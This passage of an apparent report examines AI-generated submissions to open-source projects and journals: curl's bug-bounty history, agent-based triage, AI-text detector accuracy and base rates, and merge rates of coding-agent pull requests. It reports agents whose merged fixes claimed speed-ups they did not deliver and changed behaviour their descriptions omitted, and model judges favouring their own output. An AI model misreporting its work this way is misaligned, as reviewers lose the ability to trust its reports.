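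Reviewers' time differs from Hardin's shared pasture in two ways. Hardin's herders only take, whereas a good contributor improves software that everyone shares and may later become a reviewer. Maintainers can also stop accepting outside submissions, and reviewers' time is open to all only because many maintainers feel obliged to answer whatever arrives.

Baltes and colleagues would change that custom. They follow the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that preserved shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. They propose requiring bug reports to include a test that reproduces the bug, and pull requests to explain what the contributor checked and how. They want the same requirements to apply to every contribution, whether or not AI use is declared, because nobody can verify that contributors disclose all of it.

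### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. In 2019 the project started a *bug bounty*, a cash reward for anyone who reported a genuine security vulnerability, through a website called HackerOne. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*.

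By then, about 5% of that year's reports to curl's bounty had proved genuine, and about 20% were AI slop. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

The other 75% of reports were neither genuine nor recognizably AI-made. Stenberg called some of them "human slop", though he often suspected that AI had been used in those too. Filtering out all the recognizable AI slop would have reduced the number of reports the team had to read for each genuine vulnerability only from 20 to 16.

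Stenberg had already tried screening reports by origin. In May 2025 he announced that reporters must declare any AI use and that he would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. Willison (2025) recorded that curl had not yet seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the declaration worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He also considered charging a fee that curl would refund for good reports, which would have cost careless reporters much more than careful ones, but he thought it hostile for an open project and didn't want to manage the money.

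Meanwhile, some AI-assisted work was becoming useful. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* counted six reports in one week, two of them obvious slop, but also noted that researchers had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities curl was about to publish.

The curl project ended its bug-bounty payments on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, and moved its security reports to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived in the first two weeks, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, couldn't tell whether the drop would last or whether the move had caused it. GitHub's reporting system didn't suit the team, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

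By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI. But Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or slightly above its level before the slop, and said that slop was no longer a problem. When someone asked what curl had done to bring this about, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

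That was a little too modest, since curl had just stopped paying for reports, which gave people hoping for quick money less reason to submit them. But ending a reward can't explain why the number of reports doubled. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better tools were the main cause. In the model, *p* had tripled, so a reporter's expected reward would have stayed the same even if *R* had fallen by two-thirds, and reporters could still earn public credit for what they found.

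The reviewers' total work grew even as the reports improved. The number of reports per genuine vulnerability had fallen from 20 to about seven, but genuine reports take more work. A false report is finished once someone has shown that it is false. For a genuine one, the team must also write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory for users. By the end of May, more than one report a day was arriving, and Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, described spending almost all his working time on them.

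In July curl refused all new vulnerability reports, regardless of who or what had produced them, except from customers with support contracts. The maintainers took holidays and went back to neglected pull requests. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, although he had feared there would be far more.

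Stenberg would not refuse reports for involving AI. When people told him in October to "ignore the slop", he replied that the reports were mostly accurate, though far too long, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed. A month earlier, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's AI scanner reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw curl had rated high severity since 2023. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025.

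### Letting machines review

If AI makes submissions easier to produce, it may make them easier to review as well. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes several projects that are trying this. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review the fix before a person decides whether to merge it. Four weeks later, by Vercel's count, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70–80% of issues. At Astro, a tool for building websites, agents reproduce the bug and ask the person who reported it to test a fix before any maintainer looks.

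An agent can save reviewers time without being very accurate. Suppose 100 submissions arrive and five are good. An agent that discards 90% of the bad ones, and 10% of the good ones by mistake, leaves an average of 14 for people to read, of which 4.5 are good. At an hour per review, people spend about three hours per accepted submission instead of 20. But the agent discards one good submission in ten before anyone reads it. Vercel reports how many issues its agents closed, but not how many they closed wrongly. Baltes and colleagues would let a tool close submissions unsupervised only after the project had measured the tool's error rate. They also point out that as long as a person must approve each contribution, human work still grows with the number of submissions. With 300 submissions instead of 100, the agent in this example would leave 42 for people to read.

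An agent's mistakes may also favour AI-written work. Language models used as judges tend to prefer their own output to work of similar quality by others. An agent with this preference could pass mediocre AI submissions and discard better ones written by people, which would amount to screening by author without anyone having chosen to. This is a good reason not to let a model rank papers or essays unsupervised. It matters less when an agent runs a program to check for a bug, because the agent's preferences don't affect whether the program fails.

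curl's experience supports this distinction. In November Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed about five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and in one case the scanner recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So it had found a real problem in 41 cases out of 45 but had usually overrated its importance. Human reporters do this too, and curl had recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg also uses AI tools to review pull requests and thinks curl would merge worse code without them, but he uses them in addition to human reviewers.

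AI can also make outside code less useful to a project by making code easy to generate. Flue, a newer project from Astro's creator, Fred Schott, automatically closes every outside pull request, including those with handwritten code, and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The maintainers' own agents can then write the code. Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says he comes to trust a particular agent setup after seeing it fix a certain kind of bug many times, which he can't do with a stranger's setup. If a maintainer can generate a fix as easily as a contributor can, the contributor helps most by reporting the problem.

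### Rationing attention

Reviewers who receive more submissions than they have time to check must leave some unread or read them less carefully. Volunteers who accept the principle "judge the code, not the coder" are still not obliged to spend 20 hours for each useful patch. But AI authorship doesn't itself add to the workload. Twenty careless reports written by people take as long to review as 20 from a chatbot, if they are equally long and equally likely to be wrong.

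Screening by origin to save time is worthwhile only if origin predicts which submissions will be bad or slow to check, and predicts this better than other facts that are as easy to see. At curl in mid-2025, recognizable AI writing was a strong sign of a worthless report. Fifteen months later, every recent report involved AI, so a rule against AI would have rejected them all, including the one about the high-severity flaw. Gatekeepers who screen by origin therefore need to keep checking whether it still predicts these problems.

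They can also ration in other ways. curl closed to everyone for a month, and since 26 October it has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help. Some projects cap the number of submissions per person. Others could require the reproducing test that Baltes and colleagues propose. Such a test used to be hard to write, so including one showed that the reporter had worked on the problem. Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. It is therefore weak evidence of effort, but a maintainer can still run it to check whether the bug is real, which shortens the review no matter who wrote the report.

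## How well AI authorship can be detected

Gatekeepers who want to screen contributions by origin usually have to detect AI authorship themselves, because few contributors identify themselves as plainly as the Matplotlib agent did. The best detectors of 2026 are very accurate on long English prose that is entirely human or entirely AI. They do much worse on mathematics, code, and text that a person and a model produced together.

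### How prose detectors work

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with words and pieces of words.) One family of detectors uses these probabilities to measure how predictable a text is. The usual measure is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of words and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to word *i* after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity is some evidence of AI authorship. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with *burstiness*, which is how much predictability varies across a text.

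Human writing can also be predictable, for example if the author has a small vocabulary or is describing a standard laboratory method. AI writing on a strange subject can be hard to predict. Binoculars, a free detector, is designed to correct for the subject by comparing the predictions of two language models.

Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect human texts, have AI models write counterparts on the same subjects, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. Pangram, the detector that editors now tend to cite, is a classifier. Its developers also search for human texts that the network wrongly flags and train it further on those, which reduces false alarms. However, nobody can check the verdict. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector has no evidence comparable to the copied source that a plagiarism checker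 can produce.

Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text, according to NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference that used the program on papers submitted to one of its tracks. Pangram flags the windows that score above 0.75. The paper's overall score is the percentage of its windows that were flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if people wrote many of its sentences.

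### Watermarks and accidental traces

An AI developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model leans towards the "green" half. The division changes from word to word, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words. Ordinary writing should contain about 50% of them, so if 140 words out of 200 are green, the excess in standard deviations is

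*z* = (140 − 100) / √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 5.7.

A result this extreme would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts. A watermark's designers can therefore calculate its false alarm rate in advance, which is not possible with any other kind of detector. Google began adding a watermark called SynthID to text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024.

A missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote something. Many models don't add one, and anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can leave it out. Rewriting the text also weakens a watermark. Code is harder to watermark than prose because often only one next word will work.

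Other traces weren't designed for detection. A pasted chatbot reply may begin with an offer to help. Some coding agents add a line to their work naming themselves as co-author. Papers may cite works that don't exist, a common error of language models. GPTZero found invented references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, and the company's Edward Tian told Fortune (2026) that about half of those papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. In the rest, the invented reference was the main sign of AI, perhaps because a model had compiled only the bibliography. GPTZero sells detection tools, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone can check whether a reference exists.

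### Choosing a threshold

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is labeled AI-written. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI-written. The *false negative rate* is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

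Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both rates for three commercial detectors and one free one. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had each of four AI models write matching passages. They declared no financial interest in the detector companies. The table shows Pangram's results at several thresholds, with misses counted only for passages written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models.

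| Threshold | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 3.8% |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 spared two human passages. Going higher gained nothing in this sample and let more AI text through.

The threshold mattered far more for another detector, OriginalityAI. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. When Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each genre, it missed under 5% in every genre and wrongly flagged at most 2.2% of human passages. But they chose those thresholds using the same passages they then scored, so an editor should expect somewhat worse results on new material. They recommend deciding how many false accusations are tolerable and then setting the threshold to match.

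### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Many detector developers report results on RAID, a public benchmark from 2024 that contains human and AI versions of abstracts, news articles, Reddit posts and other texts. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), Pangram's own description of the May 2026 version of its detector, reports an accuracy of 99.26% on 66,855 texts from RAID. It also warns against relying on public benchmarks, because a developer can train a detector on them.

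Epoch AI avoided this problem by making new test material. It collected 495 passages that 99 established writers had published before 2022, and had three leading models write new passages in the same genres (blogs, fiction and scientific writing). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested the next version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from a period it treated as free of AI text. Pangram reports its own figures for that version in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). The most recent test, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets.

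| Test | Pangram version | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 version, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the model |
| Masrour and colleagues (vendor), RAID | 3.3 | 0.01% | 0.93% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Glickenhaus and colleagues (vendor) | 4 | 0.0041% | 0.34% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts |
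| Desai and colleagues (partly vendor) | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

None of the outside tests is large enough to confirm the vendor's figure of 0.0041%, or one false alarm in about 24,000 texts. When a test of *n* texts produces no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.03% for the 9,687 in Desai and colleagues' test. The second test isn't fully independent, because one of its authors works at Pangram and another also signed the Pangram 4 report. Still, the outside results all suggest a low false-alarm rate, and the web-page test found only one false alarm per 10,000 pages. The chance that a flagged submission is actually AI-written also depends on how common AI work is among the submissions.

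Other detectors can be much worse. In Epoch AI's test, OriginalityAI flagged 16 of 165 passages of human fiction, while GPTZero and Pangram flagged none. In *Watching the detectors* (2026), Patrick Traynor and his colleagues at the University of Florida ran five popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 computer-security papers from before ChatGPT and on AI-written counterparts. They found false positive rates from 0.05% to 68.6% and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%, and Traynor concluded that nobody should use these tools to decide cases. Two of the five did well until the researchers had the model change its vocabulary, so the very high false positive rates are a reason to avoid particular products, while missed AI text is a more general problem.

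How well a detector works depends on the style of the text. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the passages and GPTZero missed 11%. For scientific writing, both missed about a quarter. Mathematics is even harder, and *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector built for mathematical text, found that Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written proofs when it worked from text extracted from a PDF. A journal that receives papers as PDFs would have the same problem.

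Detectors are also less accurate on text from new models until their developers retrain them. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that the previous version had been passing some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. An accuracy figure measured in the spring may therefore be too high by the summer.

General-purpose chatbots have recently become good at detecting AI-written text. In May 2026 people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. That had been a poor method in 2024, when GPT-4o correctly identified whether prose was written by a human or AI 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon now catches as much fully AI-written text as Pangram 4.1, and it wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. Chatbots can also give reasons, though not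 always good ones. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a text's mention of an early date as proof that a human wrote it. On AI-written versions of human material, its accuracy was 80% overall but 35% when it gave this reason.

The same models can often name a human author, which matters to journals that hide names from reviewers. Claude Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of preprints that appeared after its training ended. It also identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, never-published reviews for a 2020 conference. It worked from the text alone. It had little success with people with little writing in its training data, so newcomers stay more anonymous than famous researchers.

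### Writers using English as a second language

AI detection got much of its bad reputation in 2023. OpenAI withdrew its detector that July, after about six months. According to StartWebTools' *How Good Are AI Detection Tools*, the detector had caught 26% of the AI writing in a set of difficult English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing.

The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), adds that the detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that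 every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was more predictable. Learners with a limited vocabulary choose common words, as chatbots do. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

Newer classifiers seem to have largely fixed this fault. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays. That is weak evidence by itself, since the company is testing its own product on essays that have been public for three years. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported that its false positive rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. This is also a vendor's claim, but it is plausible because a short text gives a detector less to analyze.

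The largest recent study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), covers only free detectors. The researchers had access to the original and professionally edited versions of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers. One researcher works for the editing company. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots could have contributed much, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The simplest predictability tests flagged almost everything. Binoculars, which also relies on predictability, flagged almost nothing, so a predictability test need not wrongly flag such writing if it corrects for what makes academic prose predictable.

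Editing by a native speaker cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of papers by native speakers, so they can't say how much of the error was due to writing in a second language. Their results do show that changing only the style of a paper can change a detector's verdict. An editor who wants to use a detector on an international journal's submissions would do well to test it first on the journal's own papers from before 2022.

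### Human readers

Most people can't recognise AI writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers did no better than chance at distinguishing human text from text by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A little training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Jakesch and colleagues got a similar result in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), in which 4,600 people read professional, dating and holiday-rental profiles. Participants took contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although models use both.

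People who often use AI for writing can detect AI text far better than people who rarely do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, paid readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, some written by people and some by models including GPT-4o and Claude. Readers who seldom used such tools did about as well as guessing, but the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. The frequent users noticed words common in AI writing, a formal tone and a lack of original ideas. eSchool News (2025) reported that Pangram was the only one of five automatic detectors in the same test to beat each of these five users individually.

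The researchers tested only five people, chosen because they were likely to be good at the task. An editor or maintainer who reads AI text every day may have the same skill. But many people will wrongly believe they have it, and their confidence is no guide unless someone has tested them on texts of known origin. Models' telltale words may also have changed since early 2025. Any practice of closing work because it "looks AI" has these weaknesses.

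### Code

Code contains fewer clues to its authorship than prose does, because the task determines much of what a program must contain and many projects use automatic formatters that standardize layout.

SemEval-2026 Task 13, an international competition, asked teams to tell human code from AI code, including code in programming languages absent from the training examples. Results use the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged items that really are AI with the share of AI items that the detector flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 0.789 on the unfamiliar material, against 0.305 for a standard older model. Another entry, *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), recognised only 76% of human code as human, so a maintainer using it would wrongly suspect about one human contributor in four.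 Most of the examples came from programming contests, so these scores may not carry over to the code that a project like Matplotlib receives.

The text of a pull request reveals more about its authorship than the code does. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 labelled as human. From the title and description alone, his program distinguished AI from human requests with an F1 score of 0.85. Adding the code, the commit messages (short notes that accompany each saved change) and other features raised this only to 0.89. In identifying which agent had made a request, the program scored 0.89 using the text and 0.59 using the code. Earlier research identified human programmers mainly by their code, so agents seem to differ from people in this respect.

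Ghaleb first removed the agents' signatures, which made little difference for most agents. GitHub Copilot, for example, began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". But the data end in July 2025, and agents' habits change. The human requests came from more popular projects on average than the agents' requests, so the program may have learned some differences between projects. At least 5% of the supposedly human requests also disclosed help from an agent, so some of the training labels were wrong.

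A detector that relies on a pull request's description can easily be wrong about the code. It would probably flag a pull request from the NuttX developer who defended writing code by hand and having AI explain it in English. It would probably miss AI-written code if a person wrote the summary themselves.

### Edited text and borrowed ideas

Rewriting AI text, by hand or with software, generally makes it harder to detect. Some detectors handle this much better than others, and developers keep retraining them to catch up. A miss rate measured on unedited chatbot output is therefore too low for authors who are trying to hide their use of AI.

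Text that a person wrote and a model then polished poses a deeper problem, because people disagree about whether it counts as AI writing. One dataset that Desai and colleagues used labels a human text as AI prose after any AI editing, even when a typical edit changed only 2% of the words. Pangram classifies such a text as human until the changes exceed a threshold. The researchers left Pangram's results on these documents out of their comparison, since its different definition would have lowered its score.

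Tests of light editing conflict for similar reasons. NeurIPS had a model proofread and lightly edit extracts from ten papers that predated ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of the edited extracts. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after a light AI edit, and none of the originals. That study counted any score of at least 0.5 as a flag, which includes text that Pangram labels "moderately AI-assisted", while NeurIPS used a threshold of 0.75. The two tests may also have defined a light edit differently. Where AI copy-editing is allowed, a score between 0.5 and 0.75 isn't proof of a breach.

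"Mixed" verdicts need the same caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays AI. When the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI, Pangram's false positive rate became much higher. GPTZero's rose only a little, but became about ten times as high when they also accepted its less confident verdicts. Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of them human, and nobody knows how many of those a model had written.

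Even the length of the windows can change the result. With Pangram's usual windows, 42.7% of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS track scored 90% or more. With windows of about 100 words, only 12.7% of the same papers did. The shorter windows also lowered the scores of ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely, from 100% to an average of 91%. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) cautions against reading such percentages as the proportion of a text that AI wrote. It also notes that Pangram's developers say version 4.1 is not meant to judge AI translations. A flag on the Portuguese-speaking chemist's translated paper would therefore mean very little.

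A prose detector also can't establish who had the idea or did the analysis. If a physicist has an agent choose the method, run the calculations and draw the conclusions, and then writes the paper by hand, the detector should classify it as human, which would be correct for the prose. Researchers have begun to build detectors for ideas, which they define as what a text claims and how it is organised. Desai and colleagues tested this on stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. Unlike a story's plot, however, much of the work behind a scientific paper isn't visible on the page.

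## What base rates do and do not justify

A maintainer who closes a pull request because it looks AI-written usually infers both that AI wrote it and that AI-written work is probably bad. These inferences depend on different facts. By April 2026, anyone who suspected AI in a report to curl was almost certainly right, yet the reports were at least as likely to be genuine as they had been before AI slop began arriving.

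### From a flag to AI authorship

The value of a detector's flag depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all submissions that are AI-written. Suppose 30% of a journal's 1,000 submissions are AI-written. The journal's detector catches 90% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 1% of human work, so it flags 270 of the 300 AI-written papers and 7 of the 700 human ones. Of those 277 flags, 97.5% are correct, a percentage called the flag's *positive predictive value*.

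Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It will flag 45 AI-written papers and about 48 human ones, so fewer than half of its flags (48.6%) will be correct. It still classifies almost 95% of the papers correctly, because most are human-written and it passes most of those. An editor who relied on that accuracy figure and treated every flag as proof would make more false accusations than correct ones.

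Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of AI-written work that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The two examples differ in both the base rate and the false positive rate. The table separates their effects, with the detector catching 90% of AI-written work throughout.

| Share of submissions that are AI-written | Flags that are right, 1% false positives | Flags that are right, 5% false positives |
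|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 48.6% |

The best detectors wrongly flag so little long English prose that the base rate hardly matters. At one false flag per 10,000 human texts, which was Pangram's rate on web pages, more than 99% of flags would be right even if only 5% of submissions were AI-written. Code is much harder to classify, and one detector entered in a competition wrongly flagged 24% of human code. If it caught 90% of AI code, only about one flag in six would be right in a project where 5% of submissions were AI-written.

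Editors seldom know the base rate, but they can estimate it from the share of submissions that the detector flags. If that share is *F*, the base rate is about (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). If the better detector above flagged 27.7% of a journal's papers, the estimate would be 0.267/0.89, or 30%. If the worse one flagged 5%, the estimate would be zero, because it would flag that many even if people had written every paper.

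### Whether flagged work is worth reading

Knowing that AI wrote a submission isn't enough to decide whether to read it. Suppose 15% of AI-written submissions and 40% of human ones merit acceptance, a review takes one hour, and a good submission is worth five hours of the reviewer's time. Reviewing a submission is then worthwhile if its chance of being good is above one in five, or 20%.

In the first example, about 43 of the 277 flagged papers (16%) would be good. This counts 15% of the 270 AI-written papers and 40% of the other 7. The journal should skip the flagged papers, because reviewing them would take 277 hours and find work worth about 217 hours. But if 25% of AI-written work were good, about 70 of the flagged papers (25%) would be good, and the same review time would find work worth 352 hours. The detector flags the same papers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from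 the quality of AI-written work.

The decision also depends on how often the detector's flags are wrong and how much a good submission is worth. In the second example, where most flags are wrong, 28% of flagged papers are good even if only 15% of AI-written work is, so the journal should read them. If a good submission were worth ten hours instead of five, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the journal should read flagged work in all of these cases.

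Editors can usually choose something between a full review and no review. Suppose a five-minute look lets an editor discard 80% of bad papers while losing only 5% of good ones. In the case where skipping all 277 flagged papers is better than reviewing them all, looking at each one would take 23 hours in total, and reviewing the 88 or so that remained would take another 88. About 41 of those would be good, worth 206 hours, for a net gain of about 95 hours. A low rate of good work can therefore justify spending less time on flagged papers without justifying rejecting them unread.

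These calculations assume that flagged AI-written papers are as good as unflagged ones, and likewise for human-written papers. That may well be false, because careful authors tend to rewrite a model's text, which makes it harder to detect and probably better. Suppose 75 of the 300 AI-written papers are good, but 25 of those 75 are among the 30 that the detector misses. Then only 19% of flagged papers are good, and the journal should skip them even though 25% of all AI-written papers are good. An editor can avoid the assumption by recording how often flagged papers turn out to be good. Whether it is fair to judge an individual author by such an average is a separate question.

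### How often maintainers merge agents' code

Researchers have looked for a link between AI authorship and quality by counting how many pull requests maintainers merge. Many use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from *coding agents*, AI agents built to write software. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the collection, compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones from popular GitHub projects in the first half of 2025.

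| Author | Merged, out of all requests | Merged, out of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% |

The last column leaves out requests that were still open. This makes the most difference for Cursor and Copilot, since more than a quarter of their requests were open.

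The agents differ more from one another than the best of them differs from people. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found a wide spread, with acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. A maintainer can therefore judge a contribution's chances of acceptance much better by knowing which agent wrote it than by knowing only that AI did.

Even the lowest of these rates is well above the 20% threshold in the example. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 61% of the 11,048 agent pull requests they had decided on. But many agent pull requests come from people who already work on the project, so these rates are weak evidence about AI-written code from strangers.

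### The sender, the task and the reviewer

It is fairer to compare work by the same person. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the merged requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. The seven-point gap in merge rates is about a third of the gap between Claude Code and people among decided requests in AIDev. The two studies cover different projects, so comparing the gaps can't show precisely how much the sender matters, but it suggests that the sender matters a good deal.

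Merge rates can also depend on who does the merging. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that six agents made to speed up software. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through a developer's own account, and that developer merged 81% to 95% of their accepted fixes. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so someone else must accept their work. Some of Codex's lead over Copilot may therefore come from developers accepting changes they requested themselves.

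In five projects with many pull requests from both agents and humans, maintainers merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the humans'. When Qi et al. counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% and 35%. That count leaves out human requests that a colleague approved and the author then merged, so the similar rates don't show that colleagues thought equally well of the two groups. Colleagues approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the humans'.

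The groups are also less distinct than their labels suggest. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent requests come through the account of a developer who often works on the project, so the studies don't compare agents with people working alone. Some of the "human" requests probably involved undisclosed AI use, which would make the measured gap too small if AI-written work is worse.

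People also give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample of merged requests, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code added or changed tests, against 4.5% of the others. For documentation, the AIDev comparison found that maintainers accepted 88.6% of Codex's requests and 85.7% of Claude Code's, but 76.5% of those from people. The overall rates would therefore mislead a project that wanted help with its documentation.

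The reviewers in these studies could often see that an agent had made a request. Qi and colleagues describe a case at crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, in which the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code. An automated review appeared within two minutes, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days because of inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it seven minutes later, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. This need not have been prejudice against AI, since a developer can ask a colleague to take a look, but the quality of the code can't explain the difference.

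Rejection is weak evidence that the work was bad. In 61% of the rejections that Qi and colleagues read, nobody had given a reason. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Reviewers may also treat requests from agents and humans differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among requests with any recorded review, people alone had reviewed 8% of those from agents and 25% of those from humans in the same projects. A project that refuses all agent work has an acceptance rate of zero for that work regardless of its quality, so it can't use that rate to justify the refusal.

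A merge doesn't prove that the work was good, either. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the speed-up the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software did in ways their descriptions didn't mention.

### Submissions to *Organization Science*

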